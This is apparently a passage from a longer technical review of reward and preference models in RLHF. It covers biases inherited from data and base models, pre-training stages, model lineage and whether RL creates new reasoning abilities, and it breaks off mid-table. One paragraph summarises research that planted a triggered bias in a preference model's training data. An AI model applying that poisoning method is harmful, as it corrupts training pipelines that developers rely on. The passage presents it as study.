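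Other biases clearly come from the data. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added short statements such as "I am a woman." to the start of responses and checked whether this changed a preference model's choices. They trained preference models from seven starting models on pairs of comments from Reddit forums, treating the comment with more upvotes as the preferred one. One preference model, based on Llama 2 7B and trained on a legal advice forum, chose the response with "I am a woman." over the same response without it 98.8% of the time. Adding the statement to the worse of two responses lowered accuracy by up to 18 percentage points.

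Before this training, the starting models differed in their preferences. Flan-T5-Large, for instance, favoured "I am white." over "I am hispanic.", while Falcon-7B did the opposite. After training on the Reddit data, the preference models consistently favoured "woman" over "man" and "black" over the other racial labels. Those trained on Anthropic's comparisons usually favoured responses without any added statement. Kumar and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to the data, because it changed with the data and was much the same across starting models.

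This seems to conflict with the results for love and freedom, especially since each Reddit forum supplied only about 10,000 comparisons. A likely explanation is that the comparisons affect some traits much more directly than others. People on Reddit often mention who they are, so a preference model can learn something about such statements from upvotes, even if what it learns is bad. Few ordinary comparisons involve choosing between love and freedom, so training does little to change the model's initial preference between them. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

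Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five familiar faults in responses: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared four preference models' choices with people's. The preference models were built on Gemma and Llama, and all were trained on the Skywork data. On average, these models disagreed with the majority of human judges 39.4% of the time, and for jargon and vagueness they disagreed more than half the time. Flattery was less of a problem, since the models favoured it about as often as people did.

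Some of these biases matched imbalances in the training data. When only one of two responses used a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was only 54.4%, yet the preference models favoured jargon far more than people did. On the rewritten responses, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the preference models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The preference models may therefore have amplified a small imbalance in the data.

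Bharadwaj and colleagues then continued training on extra comparisons in which the rejected response had the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, with little change in RewardBench scores. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose slightly for flattery and lists. This shows that better comparisons can reduce a bias, but not that the original comparisons caused all of it. The study did not measure how the starting models would have judged the same responses, so those models may also have contributed to the preference for jargon.

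Cleaning up the data has not eliminated these problems. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still found biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence in five high-quality preference models. It also found that their scores depended on the order of answers and favoured the writing styles of particular language models.

The comparisons may also explain why, in the exhaustive token search, several preference models gave very low scores to words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", even as answers to a positive question. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe responses that people reject, so training to avoid harm teaches the model to penalize the words themselves. They did not test this by changing the data.

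### Political leanings

Political bias is harder to assign to either source. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to help write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic. Three released preference models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. These models had learned from ordinary human preferences, so the bias could have come from the people who made the choices.

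Fulay and colleagues then trained their own preference models to score true statements above false ones, using facts about science, well-known entities and everyday life. They started from three sizes of Pythia and removed the small amount of political content they found in the data. The models still favoured left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and larger models usually did so more strongly. They leaned left on climate and labour unions but right on taxes.

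The team also trained a simple model that used only short sequences of words, to check whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared a style. A shared style could explain the result for one dataset, but not for the other three. One possible explanation is that the models learned during pre-training which political positions tend to go with which factual claims. The team used only pre-trained models from the Pythia family, so the experiment can't show whether another starting model would lean the same way.

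Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the scores of seven released preference models with the answers that different groups of Americans gave to opinion surveys. How closely the scores matched people's opinions depended mostly on the model, but the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best-matched groups included people from the South and people with less formal education. The similarity across models suggests a common cause, which could be similar pre-training text, similar comparisons or both.

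### How much reaches the target model

A bias in the scores matters mainly if it changes what the target model writes. The formula for the optimum shows roughly how this could happen. Suppose a preference model scores "Freedom" 0.5 higher than "Love", and $\beta = 0.5$. The optimum multiplies the target model's odds of answering "Freedom" rather than "Love" by $e^1$, or about 2.7. If the target model is also a Llama model and already favours "Freedom" by 3 to 1, the final odds are about 8 to 1. Using the same family for both models therefore counts the family's bias twice, once through the reference probabilities and once through the scores.

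Real runs may fall well short of this. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes an experiment that planted a bias in a preference model's training data, so that the model favoured a certain kind of response whenever a trigger document appeared. The preference model's scores showed a strong bias, 0.48 and 0.53 on two datasets, but the target model shifted by only about 0.08 and 0.12, roughly 17% to 23% as much. The paper attributes the loss partly to the KL penalty, so more of the bias might transfer under a weaker penalty. An inherited bias could also behave differently from a planted one, since it may affect every prompt and not only those with a trigger.

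Christian and colleagues argue that the highest-scoring words matter for target models because reinforcement learning pushes towards high scores, but they did not train a target model. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would be to train the same target model twice, once with a Llama-based preference model and once with a Gemma-based one.

Target models can also keep traits from their own starting point. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, gave models short scenes in which someone has to comment on, say, a friend's disappointing cake. The model chose from eight comments, such as "not amazing". The researchers then used a formula from research on human politeness to estimate how much weight the choices gave to being informative, to the friend's feelings, and to how the speaker comes across.

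Researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each of two preference datasets, using both DPO and PPO, for eight combinations in total. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Anthropic's comparisons generally led to more weight on feelings, and a dataset of AI judgments led to more weight on information. But under both datasets and both algorithms, the Qwen models still put more weight on information than the Llama models did, and less on how the speaker comes across. All the PPO runs used the same preference model, so a difference between preference models can't explain this gap.

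The one exception was the formula's estimate of the balance between honesty and kindness that a speaker wants to project. All four PPO runs converged to about the same value, but Qwen and Llama stayed further apart with DPO. Training lasted only one pass through the data, so longer runs might have reduced the other differences too.

The results for Qwen also show that scores for one-word answers may be a poor guide to behaviour. Qwen ranked communion words higher than Llama did when used as a preference model, but it generally gave less weight to a friend's feelings when used as a target model commenting on the friend's cake. The two experiments used different sizes of Qwen in different roles, so they don't contradict each other, but a high score for "love" is not enough to predict kinder responses. Christian and colleagues also searched for high-scoring answers several tokens long and found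 similar themes, although many of these answers were ungrammatical strings that a target model would be very unlikely to write.

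## Experiments on the preference model's starting point

Training a preference model from random weights would prevent it from inheriting a language model's values, but human comparisons contain too little information to make this work. A choice between two responses conveys at most one bit, so Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2-Chat amount to at most 175 kilobytes, and most projects have far fewer comparisons. This is much too little to teach a model English, let alone the facts it needs to recognize an inaccurate summary. Developers therefore start from a language model, and choose which one to use and whether to train it further before using human comparisons.

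### Practice on web votes

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an extra training stage called preference model pre-training, which uses forum users' votes on one another's posts. These votes provide far more comparisons than any developer could pay for. The model first learns to predict the next token, then learns to score highly rated posts above poorly rated ones, and finally trains on comparisons people made for the project. The extra stage helped mostly when there were fewer than about 10,000 of these project comparisons. Anthropic also used the stage for its 2022 assistant, which had many more.

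Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tried the idea on a much larger scale at Alibaba. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers to questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The answers in each pair had different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes).

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 pairs from a single forum scored 84.4 on RewardBench when the forum was Stack Exchange, 77.0 when it was Reddit and 69.0 when it was Quora. Using only Stack Exchange's mathematics board gave 83.3, so most of what the model learned applied well beyond the topic of the posts.

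The preference model partly learned to favour long answers. Early in training, it picked the higher-voted answer 82% of the time when that answer was longer, but only 57% of the time when it was shorter. Further training slowly improved its accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer had more votes, while its accuracy on the other pairs changed little.

With more forum data, the models got better at spotting planted errors and off-topic answers, and the larger ones also got better at recognizing correct answers in maths, coding and science. The models did not get better at predicting the opinions of people or GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect this is partly because the models came to rely less on length and formatting, which some of the judges still favoured.

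The team then trained the 72-billion-parameter model on three public preference datasets, with and without the forum stage, to see whether that stage reduces the need for other comparisons. The table gives accuracy adjusted for length and formatting. The figures for checkable answers are averages over eight tests.

| Later training data | Checkable answers, without forum stage | Checkable answers, with forum stage | People's choices, without forum stage | People's choices, with forum stage |
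|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 comparisons | 69.7 | 74.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 | 72.2 | 75.5 | 65.1 | 66.9 |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 68.1 | 68.9 |

Preference models trained with the forum stage and 7,000 comparisons did better than those trained without it on 100,000 comparisons, but worse than those trained without it on 800,000. The datasets also differ in quality, so this shows only roughly how much comparison data the forum stage saves. The benefit shrank as the later dataset grew, as it had for Askell and colleagues, but it took far more data for the benefit to become small.

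The forum stage also helped in reinforcement learning. The team trained two 72-billion-parameter preference models on Alibaba's own comparisons, one with the forum stage and one without, and used each to train the reasoning model QwQ-32B. On in-house tests, the forum stage added 7.9 points for coding, 5.0 for following instructions, 4.6 for creative writing, 2.3 for maths and 1.1 for open questions. On public tests, it added 2.1 points on Arena-Hard and 0.1 on AlpacaEval.

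The largest of these gains was in coding, where developers least need a preference model because programs can often check the answers. For subjective qualities, Wang and colleagues think better labelling would improve preference models more than additional forum data.

### Learning to tell language models apart

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed an extra training stage that needs no judgments of quality, not even votes. Their method, POLAR, builds on the result behind DPO. If the log-ratio of two language models can serve as a score, then a score also measures how the two models differ. They reasoned that a model trained to tell language models apart would be well prepared to learn any particular standard of quality.

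To make a training example, software takes the opening of a text and has one language model continue it twice, giving $a_1$ and $a_2$. A different language model continues it once, giving $b$. The preference model learns to give a higher score to the pair from the same model:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, a_1, a_2) - r(x, a_1, b)\big)$$

The continuations came from 184 models and training checkpoints and totalled 3.6 trillion tokens, an amount more typical of language-model pre-training. The preference models had 1.8 billion or 7 billion parameters and started from pre-trained InternLM2.5 models.

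People then ranked three responses to each of 150,000 prompts, and the preference model learned to score the second-best above the worst, using the best as a reference. POLAR therefore also needs a reference response during reinforcement learning, and scores the target model's response by comparing it with the reference. A person or a strong language model can write the reference, but every prompt needs one.

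The reference makes POLAR's main results hard to compare with those of ordinary preference models. On science and engineering questions, for example, the 7-billion-parameter POLAR model predicted human rankings 81.0% of the time, against 54.8% for the best alternative. The alternatives could also use the reference if it helped, but they hadn't been trained to use it.

A better test is to remove one ingredient at a time. Dou and colleagues did this, using PPO to train the target model InternLM3-8B-Instruct, which averaged 56.5 on 20 benchmarks before PPO.

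| Preference model used in PPO | Target model's average, 1.8B preference model | Target model's average, 7B preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no reference | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| With reference, no POLAR pre-training | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| With reference and POLAR pre-training | 62.6 | 63.2 |

POLAR's pre-training added 2 to 3 points, and the references added 1 to 2. Copying the references did not explain the improvement, because supervised fine-tuning on them left the target model at 56.4. Preference models without the pre-training still predicted human choices competitively but were clearly worse for training a target model, so testing prediction accuracy alone would have missed much of the method's value.

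### Raw and instruction-tuned starting models

Few developers can process trillions of tokens for a preference model, so most start from a released language model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 preference models to see how much the choice of starting model matters. Their benchmark covers six areas. In most of them, a preference model must score one correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing gets 25%.

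The training data were Skywork's 80,000 comparisons and 270,000 AI-judged comparisons from Tülu 3. These are the best results from each smaller starting model when trained on both datasets.

| Starting model | Average | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pre-trained only | 64.9 | 61.2 | 82.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | 68.2 | 57.9 | 89.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 68.7 | 62.8 | 86.0 |
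| Tülu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 61.7 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 61.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pre-trained only | 68.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 71.6 | 79.8 |

The first five all derive from the same pre-trained Llama model. Starting from Meta's instruction-tuned version rather than the pre-trained one added 7.9 points, and the equivalent change for Qwen added 5.1. The starting model's particular strengths and weaknesses also seem to carry over to the preference model. For instance, Tülu's safety performance declined somewhat after the supervised stage, and so did that of the preference models built on the later versions.

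Malik and colleagues conclude that maths scores depend overwhelmingly on the starting model and show no clear trend with the preference data. The Qwen-based preference model scored 71.6, higher than even the one based on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, at 69.9. However, Qwen's advantage nearly vanished when the training data came only from Tülu 3. Preference models built from the five instruction-tuned starting models in the table then scored between 61.7 and 64.5, compared with between 57.9 and 71.6 when the data came only from Skywork. The maths section has 183 prompts, so differences of a few points may be chance, but the 7-point gap between Qwen's results with the two datasets suggests that the data mattered too.

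In other areas the data mattered more. For preference models that started from Tülu's supervised version, switching from Tülu's comparisons to Skywork's raised the score for recognizing on-topic answers from 71.3 to 93.7 but lowered the score for recognizing factual errors from 74.3 to 62.9.

### Seventeen preference models and one target model

A high benchmark score is useful only if it leads to better responses. In best-of-N sampling, preference models with higher scores tended to pick better responses. Malik and colleagues used a supervised fine-tuned Tülu 3 8B to write 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, then had each of 113 preference models pick one response per prompt. The preference models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked.

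PPO gave a very different result. The target was the same Tülu model, which the team trained with 17 of the preference models. Before PPO, the target averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO on Tülu's comparisons averaged 60.3. For each preference model, the team reported the best checkpoint across several settings.

| Preference models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
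|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a Tülu model, trained on data that included Tülu's comparisons | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| From a Tülu model, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| From a Tülu model, trained only on Skywork's comparisons | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| From Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine preference models in the top row had benchmark scores spanning almost 19 points, but the PPO results hardly differed. The best PPO result, 60.7, came from a preference model that scored only 55.5 on the benchmark. A very low score did predict failure, so the benchmark can at least rule out bad preference models.

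The preference models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, but they worked poorly for training the target model. The highest-scoring of them raised the target model's average by only 0.4 points, to 54.5. One of the deliberately poor preference models, with a benchmark score of 22.1, did almost as well.

Some of the 17 preference models differ only in their starting point, which makes the comparison stronger. When trained on Tülu's comparisons with the same learning rate and number of epochs, two preference models that started from Tülu's supervised version gave PPO results of 59.5 and 60.3, while one that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave 56.4. When trained on both Tülu's and Skywork's data, one that started from Tülu's version gave 60.4, and two that started from Llama gave 54.5 and 55.8. The prompts in the preference data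 mattered less than the starting point. Under the same settings, a preference model that started from Tülu's version and was trained only on Skywork's data gave 58.5.

Malik and colleagues therefore advise choosing a preference model of the same lineage as the target model. Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct count as different lineages here, even though both come from Meta's pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. The team used only preference models that split text into tokens in the same way as the target model, because mixing tokenizers is complicated. This experiment therefore included no Qwen or Gemma models.

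### Why a good judge might be a poor teacher

Liu and colleagues point out that a preference model that is accurate on one set of responses may not be accurate on another. PPO keeps changing the responses that the preference model has to score, whereas best-of-N mostly avoids this problem because the target model stays the same. But PPO changed the target model in all 17 runs, and in the matched comparisons the preference models had learned from the same data. The problem could therefore explain the gap only if the preference models that started from Llama Instruct were worse at judging unfamiliar responses, even though they were better at judging the benchmark's responses.

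Preference models also have a slight bias towards responses from their own model family. Malik and colleagues had preference models rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts, and those based on Tülu, Llama and Qwen each ranked their own family's responses higher than the other preference models did. This bias might train the target model towards a style that doesn't suit it. It seems unlikely to explain a loss of several points, though, because it was slight and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is itself a capable model.

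An explanation based on the size of the score differences fits the results better. Razin and colleagues showed that small differences slow PPO but don't affect best-of-N. If the Llama-based models gave most of the Tülu model's responses similar scores, they would do well at best-of-N and badly at PPO, which is what happened. The gap remained when the team weakened the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325, but that change would compensate only for score differences about a third smaller. Measuring the spread of each preference model's scores on the target model's responses would test this explanation directly.

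The value model could also be involved, because many PPO runs initialize it from the preference model. Changing the preference model's starting point may therefore give the value model a worse one.

Other results suggest that the target and preference models don't generally need to share a lineage. Amazon's Rufus-Air improved a GLM model using a preference model based on Qwen. The POLAR experiments are a broader check, because Dou and colleagues also used five ordinary preference models from four families to train each of four target models. The table shows how many points PPO added to each target model's average.

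| Preference model and its family | InternLM3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward 7B (InternLM) | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| InternLM2-Reward 20B (InternLM) | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B (Llama) | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B (Gemma) | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| WorldPM 72B (Qwen) | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.7 |

The two InternLM preference models worked best on the InternLM target, which is weak evidence that shared lineage helps. But the Llama target gained slightly more from the Gemma-based and Qwen-based preference models than from the Llama-based one, and WorldPM helped the InternLM target as much as it helped either Qwen target. POLAR's own 7-billion-parameter model, which started from InternLM, added 6.0 to 9.0 points to all four targets.

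These preference models differ in size and training data, which could easily hide a small advantage from shared lineage. Still, the table doesn't show a collapse like the one with the Tülu target. It seems likely that lineage matters in some setups, perhaps through the scale of the scores, but that preference models can also train unrelated models. Either way, Malik and colleagues sensibly advise applying the training recipe of a high-scoring preference model to a model related to the target, instead of simply downloading the highest-scoring one.

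### Preference models that write their judgments

Instead of adding a scoring layer, developers can keep the language model's original output layer and have the preference model write its judgment. Its prompt then contains instructions, the user's prompt and two responses, and its own response is a verdict, "A" or "B", often after some reasoning. If people preferred A, training on the verdict minimizes

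$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{"A"} \mid \text{instructions}, x, y_A, y_B)$$

Judging becomes another task of producing text from a prompt, which the starting model can already do. The model can also use more computation on a difficult comparison by reasoning for longer.

It is not yet clear whether preference models are more accurate with a scoring layer or when they write judgments. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), models with a scoring layer are better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improve little even at 70 billion, while those that write judgments improve substantially between 7 and 32 billion. In *RRC* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model both ways on one dataset, and the version that wrote judgments did much better. But the dataset included people's written reasons for their choices, which could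 teach that version to reason but couldn't help the one with a scoring layer. On RewardBench 2 in 2025, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model with a scoring layer led with 84.1, ahead of the general-purpose models Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5), which Google and Anthropic have since replaced.

When Wang, Zhu and colleagues used their two 3-billion-parameter models for reinforcement learning, most of the advantage of written judgments disappeared. They call this result preliminary and attribute it to how developers turn verdicts into scores. The usual method is to compare each response with a reference response and use the probability of the winning verdict as the score. But after a chain of reasoning, the model usually gives its verdict a probability close to 1. A response slightly better than the reference and one far better may both get 0.99, so the target model can't learn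 which is better.

One solution is to score each response in proportion to the number of others it beats. The target model writes several responses to a prompt, and the preference model compares them with one another. To save computation, the preference model can instead compare each response with a few fixed ones. Comparing eight responses with two fixed ones takes 16 comparisons, while comparing every pair among the eight takes 28. Counting wins instead of using the verdict's probability raised the target model's score from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard v2.

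Reasoning before the verdict can itself make a preference model worse at training a target model. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, using Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter model on Reddit users' votes for stories, and it matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. This larger model then labelled the training data for the smaller judges and later rated the target models' stories. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict.

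At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the large model on human-written stories more often than verdict-only judges did. But when the judges were used to train target models with online DPO, the verdict-only judges produced a better peak result in seven of eight matched comparisons. When the judge and target model had 4 billion parameters each, the target model peaked at an Elo rating of 961 with the verdict-only judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. On the usual scale of Elo, the chess rating system, this gap means winning about 71% of the time. By step 460, the target model trained with the reasoning judge had fallen to 501, below the 542 reached with an untrained reasoning judge. Reasoning judges from partway through their own training sometimes produced better target models than the more accurate final versions did.

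The verdict-only judges were also trained differently, with supervised fine-tuning rather than GRPO, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference in results. The large model that rated the stories was another verdict-only judge trained with supervised fine-tuning. If it makes the same errors as the small verdict-only judges, it would overrate the target models that exploit those errors. Raychev and colleagues tried a different judge in a limited follow-up, but the results were inconclusive.

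## Experiments on the target model's starting point and the prompts

A preference model can reward only responses that the target model writes, so the target model's starting point limits what training can reinforce. Researchers have tested how strict this limit is by changing the target model before reinforcement learning begins and by changing the prompts.

### Raising and lowering the chance of one response

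Clay and colleagues needed a behaviour whose probability they could measure exactly, so they trained models to write the film line comparing life to a box of chocolates. They left one version of each model unmodified, fine-tuned another to make the line more likely, and fine-tuned a third until the line almost never appeared. They then trained every version with reinforcement learning, using an all-or-nothing reward for responses that contained the exact line. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained it before and after this training.

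| Model | Chance raised first | Unmodified | Chance lowered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 → 100 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8 → 99.6 | 3.5 → 99.9 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0 → 98.7 | 0.5 → 10.0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0 → 92.5 | 0.3 → 0.7 | 0 → 0 |

The unmodified models differ in size as well as in their starting chance, but size can't explain the pattern. The small Qwen3-1.7B learned the line almost perfectly once fine-tuning had raised its chance to 14%, while the unmodified Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four, never learned it. Sampling explains much of the pattern. A line with a 3.5% chance per response appears at least once in 25% of groups of eight responses, while a line with a 0.5% chance appears in only 4% of them.

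The team then tried a competition maths problem with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The problem asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The solutions form two families, of 67 and 51 pairs, that share only (0, 0), so the answer is 117. A model that counts (0, 0) twice gets 118.

Another experiment compared the all-or-nothing reward with one that gave partial credit for steps. A language model with 32 billion parameters checked each response for five steps, such as setting up a factorization and subtracting the overlap. Later steps earned more, all five together earned 0.6, and the correct answer earned 1. The incorrect answer 118 also earned 0.6.

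| Version of the model | Correct before training | After all-or-nothing reward | After credit for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance raised first | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Chance lowered first | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unmodified model started with about the same chance of success as Qwen2-7B had with the film line, but the all-or-nothing reward helped it far less. So there is no single starting probability above which training works. The difference may be because the film line always consists of the same tokens, so each success directly makes the next more likely, while two correct solutions to a maths problem may have few tokens in common.

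Giving credit for steps helped the unmodified model greatly, but it was not enough for the model that had been fine-tuned to avoid the correct answer. That model's average reward rose to about 0.6, the most a response could earn without the correct answer, so it apparently relearned the steps but not the answer.

### Solving problems more often, or solving more problems

The results with all-or-nothing rewards fit an earlier finding. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models' performance in maths, coding and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one maths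 benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

Both results can come from the same training run. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. But the share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from about 96% to 50%, because the model nearly always solved the second problem at least once before training and never does afterward. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

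A model with hundreds of attempts could guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. The pattern was the same in coding, where passing every test by guessing is nearly impossible.

They also found that the starting model was already quite likely to write the trained models' solutions. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model find solutions more reliably but doesn't give it new ones. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. A light KL penalty made pass@128 much worse but had little effect on single-attempt accuracy. This is surprising because developers use the penalty partly to preserve the starting model's range of responses.

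Fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, raised pass@k at every number of attempts, so the starting model's limits were not permanent.

### The dispute over new abilities

Clay and colleagues argue that the limit comes from all-or-nothing rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself. Their best evidence is the rise from 3.9% to 92.2% when the model received credit for steps. They also report that the trained model combined partial steps into solutions unlike the one used for fine-tuning.

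This impressive result does not refute Yue and colleagues, because a model that succeeds 3.9% of the time would solve the problem within 128 attempts more than 99% of the time. By the pass@k measure, it already had the ability. The cases that started at zero are a better test, and none of them succeeded. Partial credit for getting close to the film line raised Qwen3-1.7B from 0.5% to 48.8%, but Qwen3-8B stayed at zero even with partial credit. The experiments therefore show that graded rewards can make rare behaviour common, but not that they can create behaviour that was absent.

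Experiments with longer training challenge Yue and colleagues' result more directly. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) report in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning found strategies that the starting model missed even with extensive sampling. The chipmaker NVIDIA, where the method originated, later reported that the method's gains eventually levelled off, and proposed sampling more responses per prompt. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would change their result, and suggested that better exploration or interaction over several turns might.

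In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model to help the starting model get past its limit. In each of three rounds, they measured which problems the model could solve within 256 attempts, chose only 20 problems near the edge of its ability, and fine-tuned it on the stronger model's solutions to them. Reinforcement learning followed. Across five starting models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This is consistent with what Yue and colleagues found about fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning, since the new material came from a stronger model here too.

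Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested where in a response the improvement from training lies. They generated each response with the starting model, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These substituted tokens made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the improvement on 120 competition problems. Just forcing the starting model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35%.

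So the starting model could do most of the reasoning, but often needed borrowed tokens to steer it in the right direction. A few tokens can change the rest of a response, and responses with borrowed tokens were nearly twice as long as the starting model's own. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tried making the starting model favour its own most likely responses more strongly, but this brought no consistent gain on these problems. That result rules out the simplest version of the claim that training only sharpens what the model can already do. It doesn't rule out Yue and colleagues' version, because a reward also identifies which of the model's responses are correct.

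The dispute matters less to someone who asks a question once than to a developer deciding what to do about prompts on which the model always fails. A correct answer that appears once in 200 attempts is nearly useless to someone asking once, whether or not researchers count it as an existing ability. For prompts that always fail, more of the same training probably won't help much, and better examples or partial credit are more promising. All of this evidence comes from fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters in these comparisons, so the largest models may be less limited.

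### From checked answers to preference scores

Most of these experiments used rewards from programs that check answers. A preference model's score should give training some direction even when no response is good, because one poor response usually scores a little higher than another. This makes the score more like credit for steps than an all-or-nothing reward. Many of the qualities that people judge, such as a polite tone or a direct answer, are also already common in a fine-tuned model's responses, so training doesn't have to discover them.

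However, the step credit that worked so well was unusually reliable. Clay and colleagues wrote the five steps by hand for a single problem whose answer they knew, and added penalties for going in circles and for leaving out a properly formatted answer. A preference model has no such list, so if all eight responses to a maths prompt are wrong, it will still rank them, perhaps by length or confidence, and training will reinforce whatever decided the ranking. An all-or-nothing checker would give all eight zero, so the target model would learn nothing from them, which is sometimes better than learning from a ranking of wrong answers.

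A graded reward can favour near misses, even when it looks harmless. When the target model was already likely to produce the film line, rewarding closeness to the line led to fewer exact matches than the all-or-nothing reward, probably because an almost correct line received nearly the full reward.

*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) studied graded rewards on the more practical task of turning written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Software scored each diagram on 38 measures of whether it followed the rules, was easy to read and matched the description. Weighting these three qualities equally worked best. Giving one quality extra weight did not improve that quality, and could make the model repeatedly produce the same kind of poor diagram.

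The starting point still mattered with these rewards. Llama 3.1 8B needed supervised fine-tuning on diagrams before reinforcement learning, while Qwen 2.5 14B hardly benefited from it and ended up matching the descriptions slightly less well. The two models differ in both size and family, so the reason for these results isn't clear. Even with graded scores, developers evidently still need to check what a particular model can already do.

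### When to fine-tune first

Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct way to make good responses more likely before reinforcement learning. The review *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it essential when a model doesn't know the task or rarely produces good samples. In the film-line experiment, for example, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-1.7B's chance of giving a good response from a level at which reinforcement learning mostly failed to one at which it nearly always succeeded.

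In full-scale training, the stage before reinforcement learning also teaches abilities that later stages depend on. Chang and colleagues wanted their model to use stable formats that checking software could read, to cover chat, maths, coding and tool use, and to handle long conversations before reinforcement learning began. They treat this stage as a way to build abilities rather than as a warm-up.

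How much fine-tuning to do is harder to decide, because the obvious measure can mislead. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on maths solutions for either 2 or 32 passes through the data, then trained both versions with the same reinforcement learning. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks, along with token entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

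| Starting version | Token entropy | Score before reinforcement learning | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
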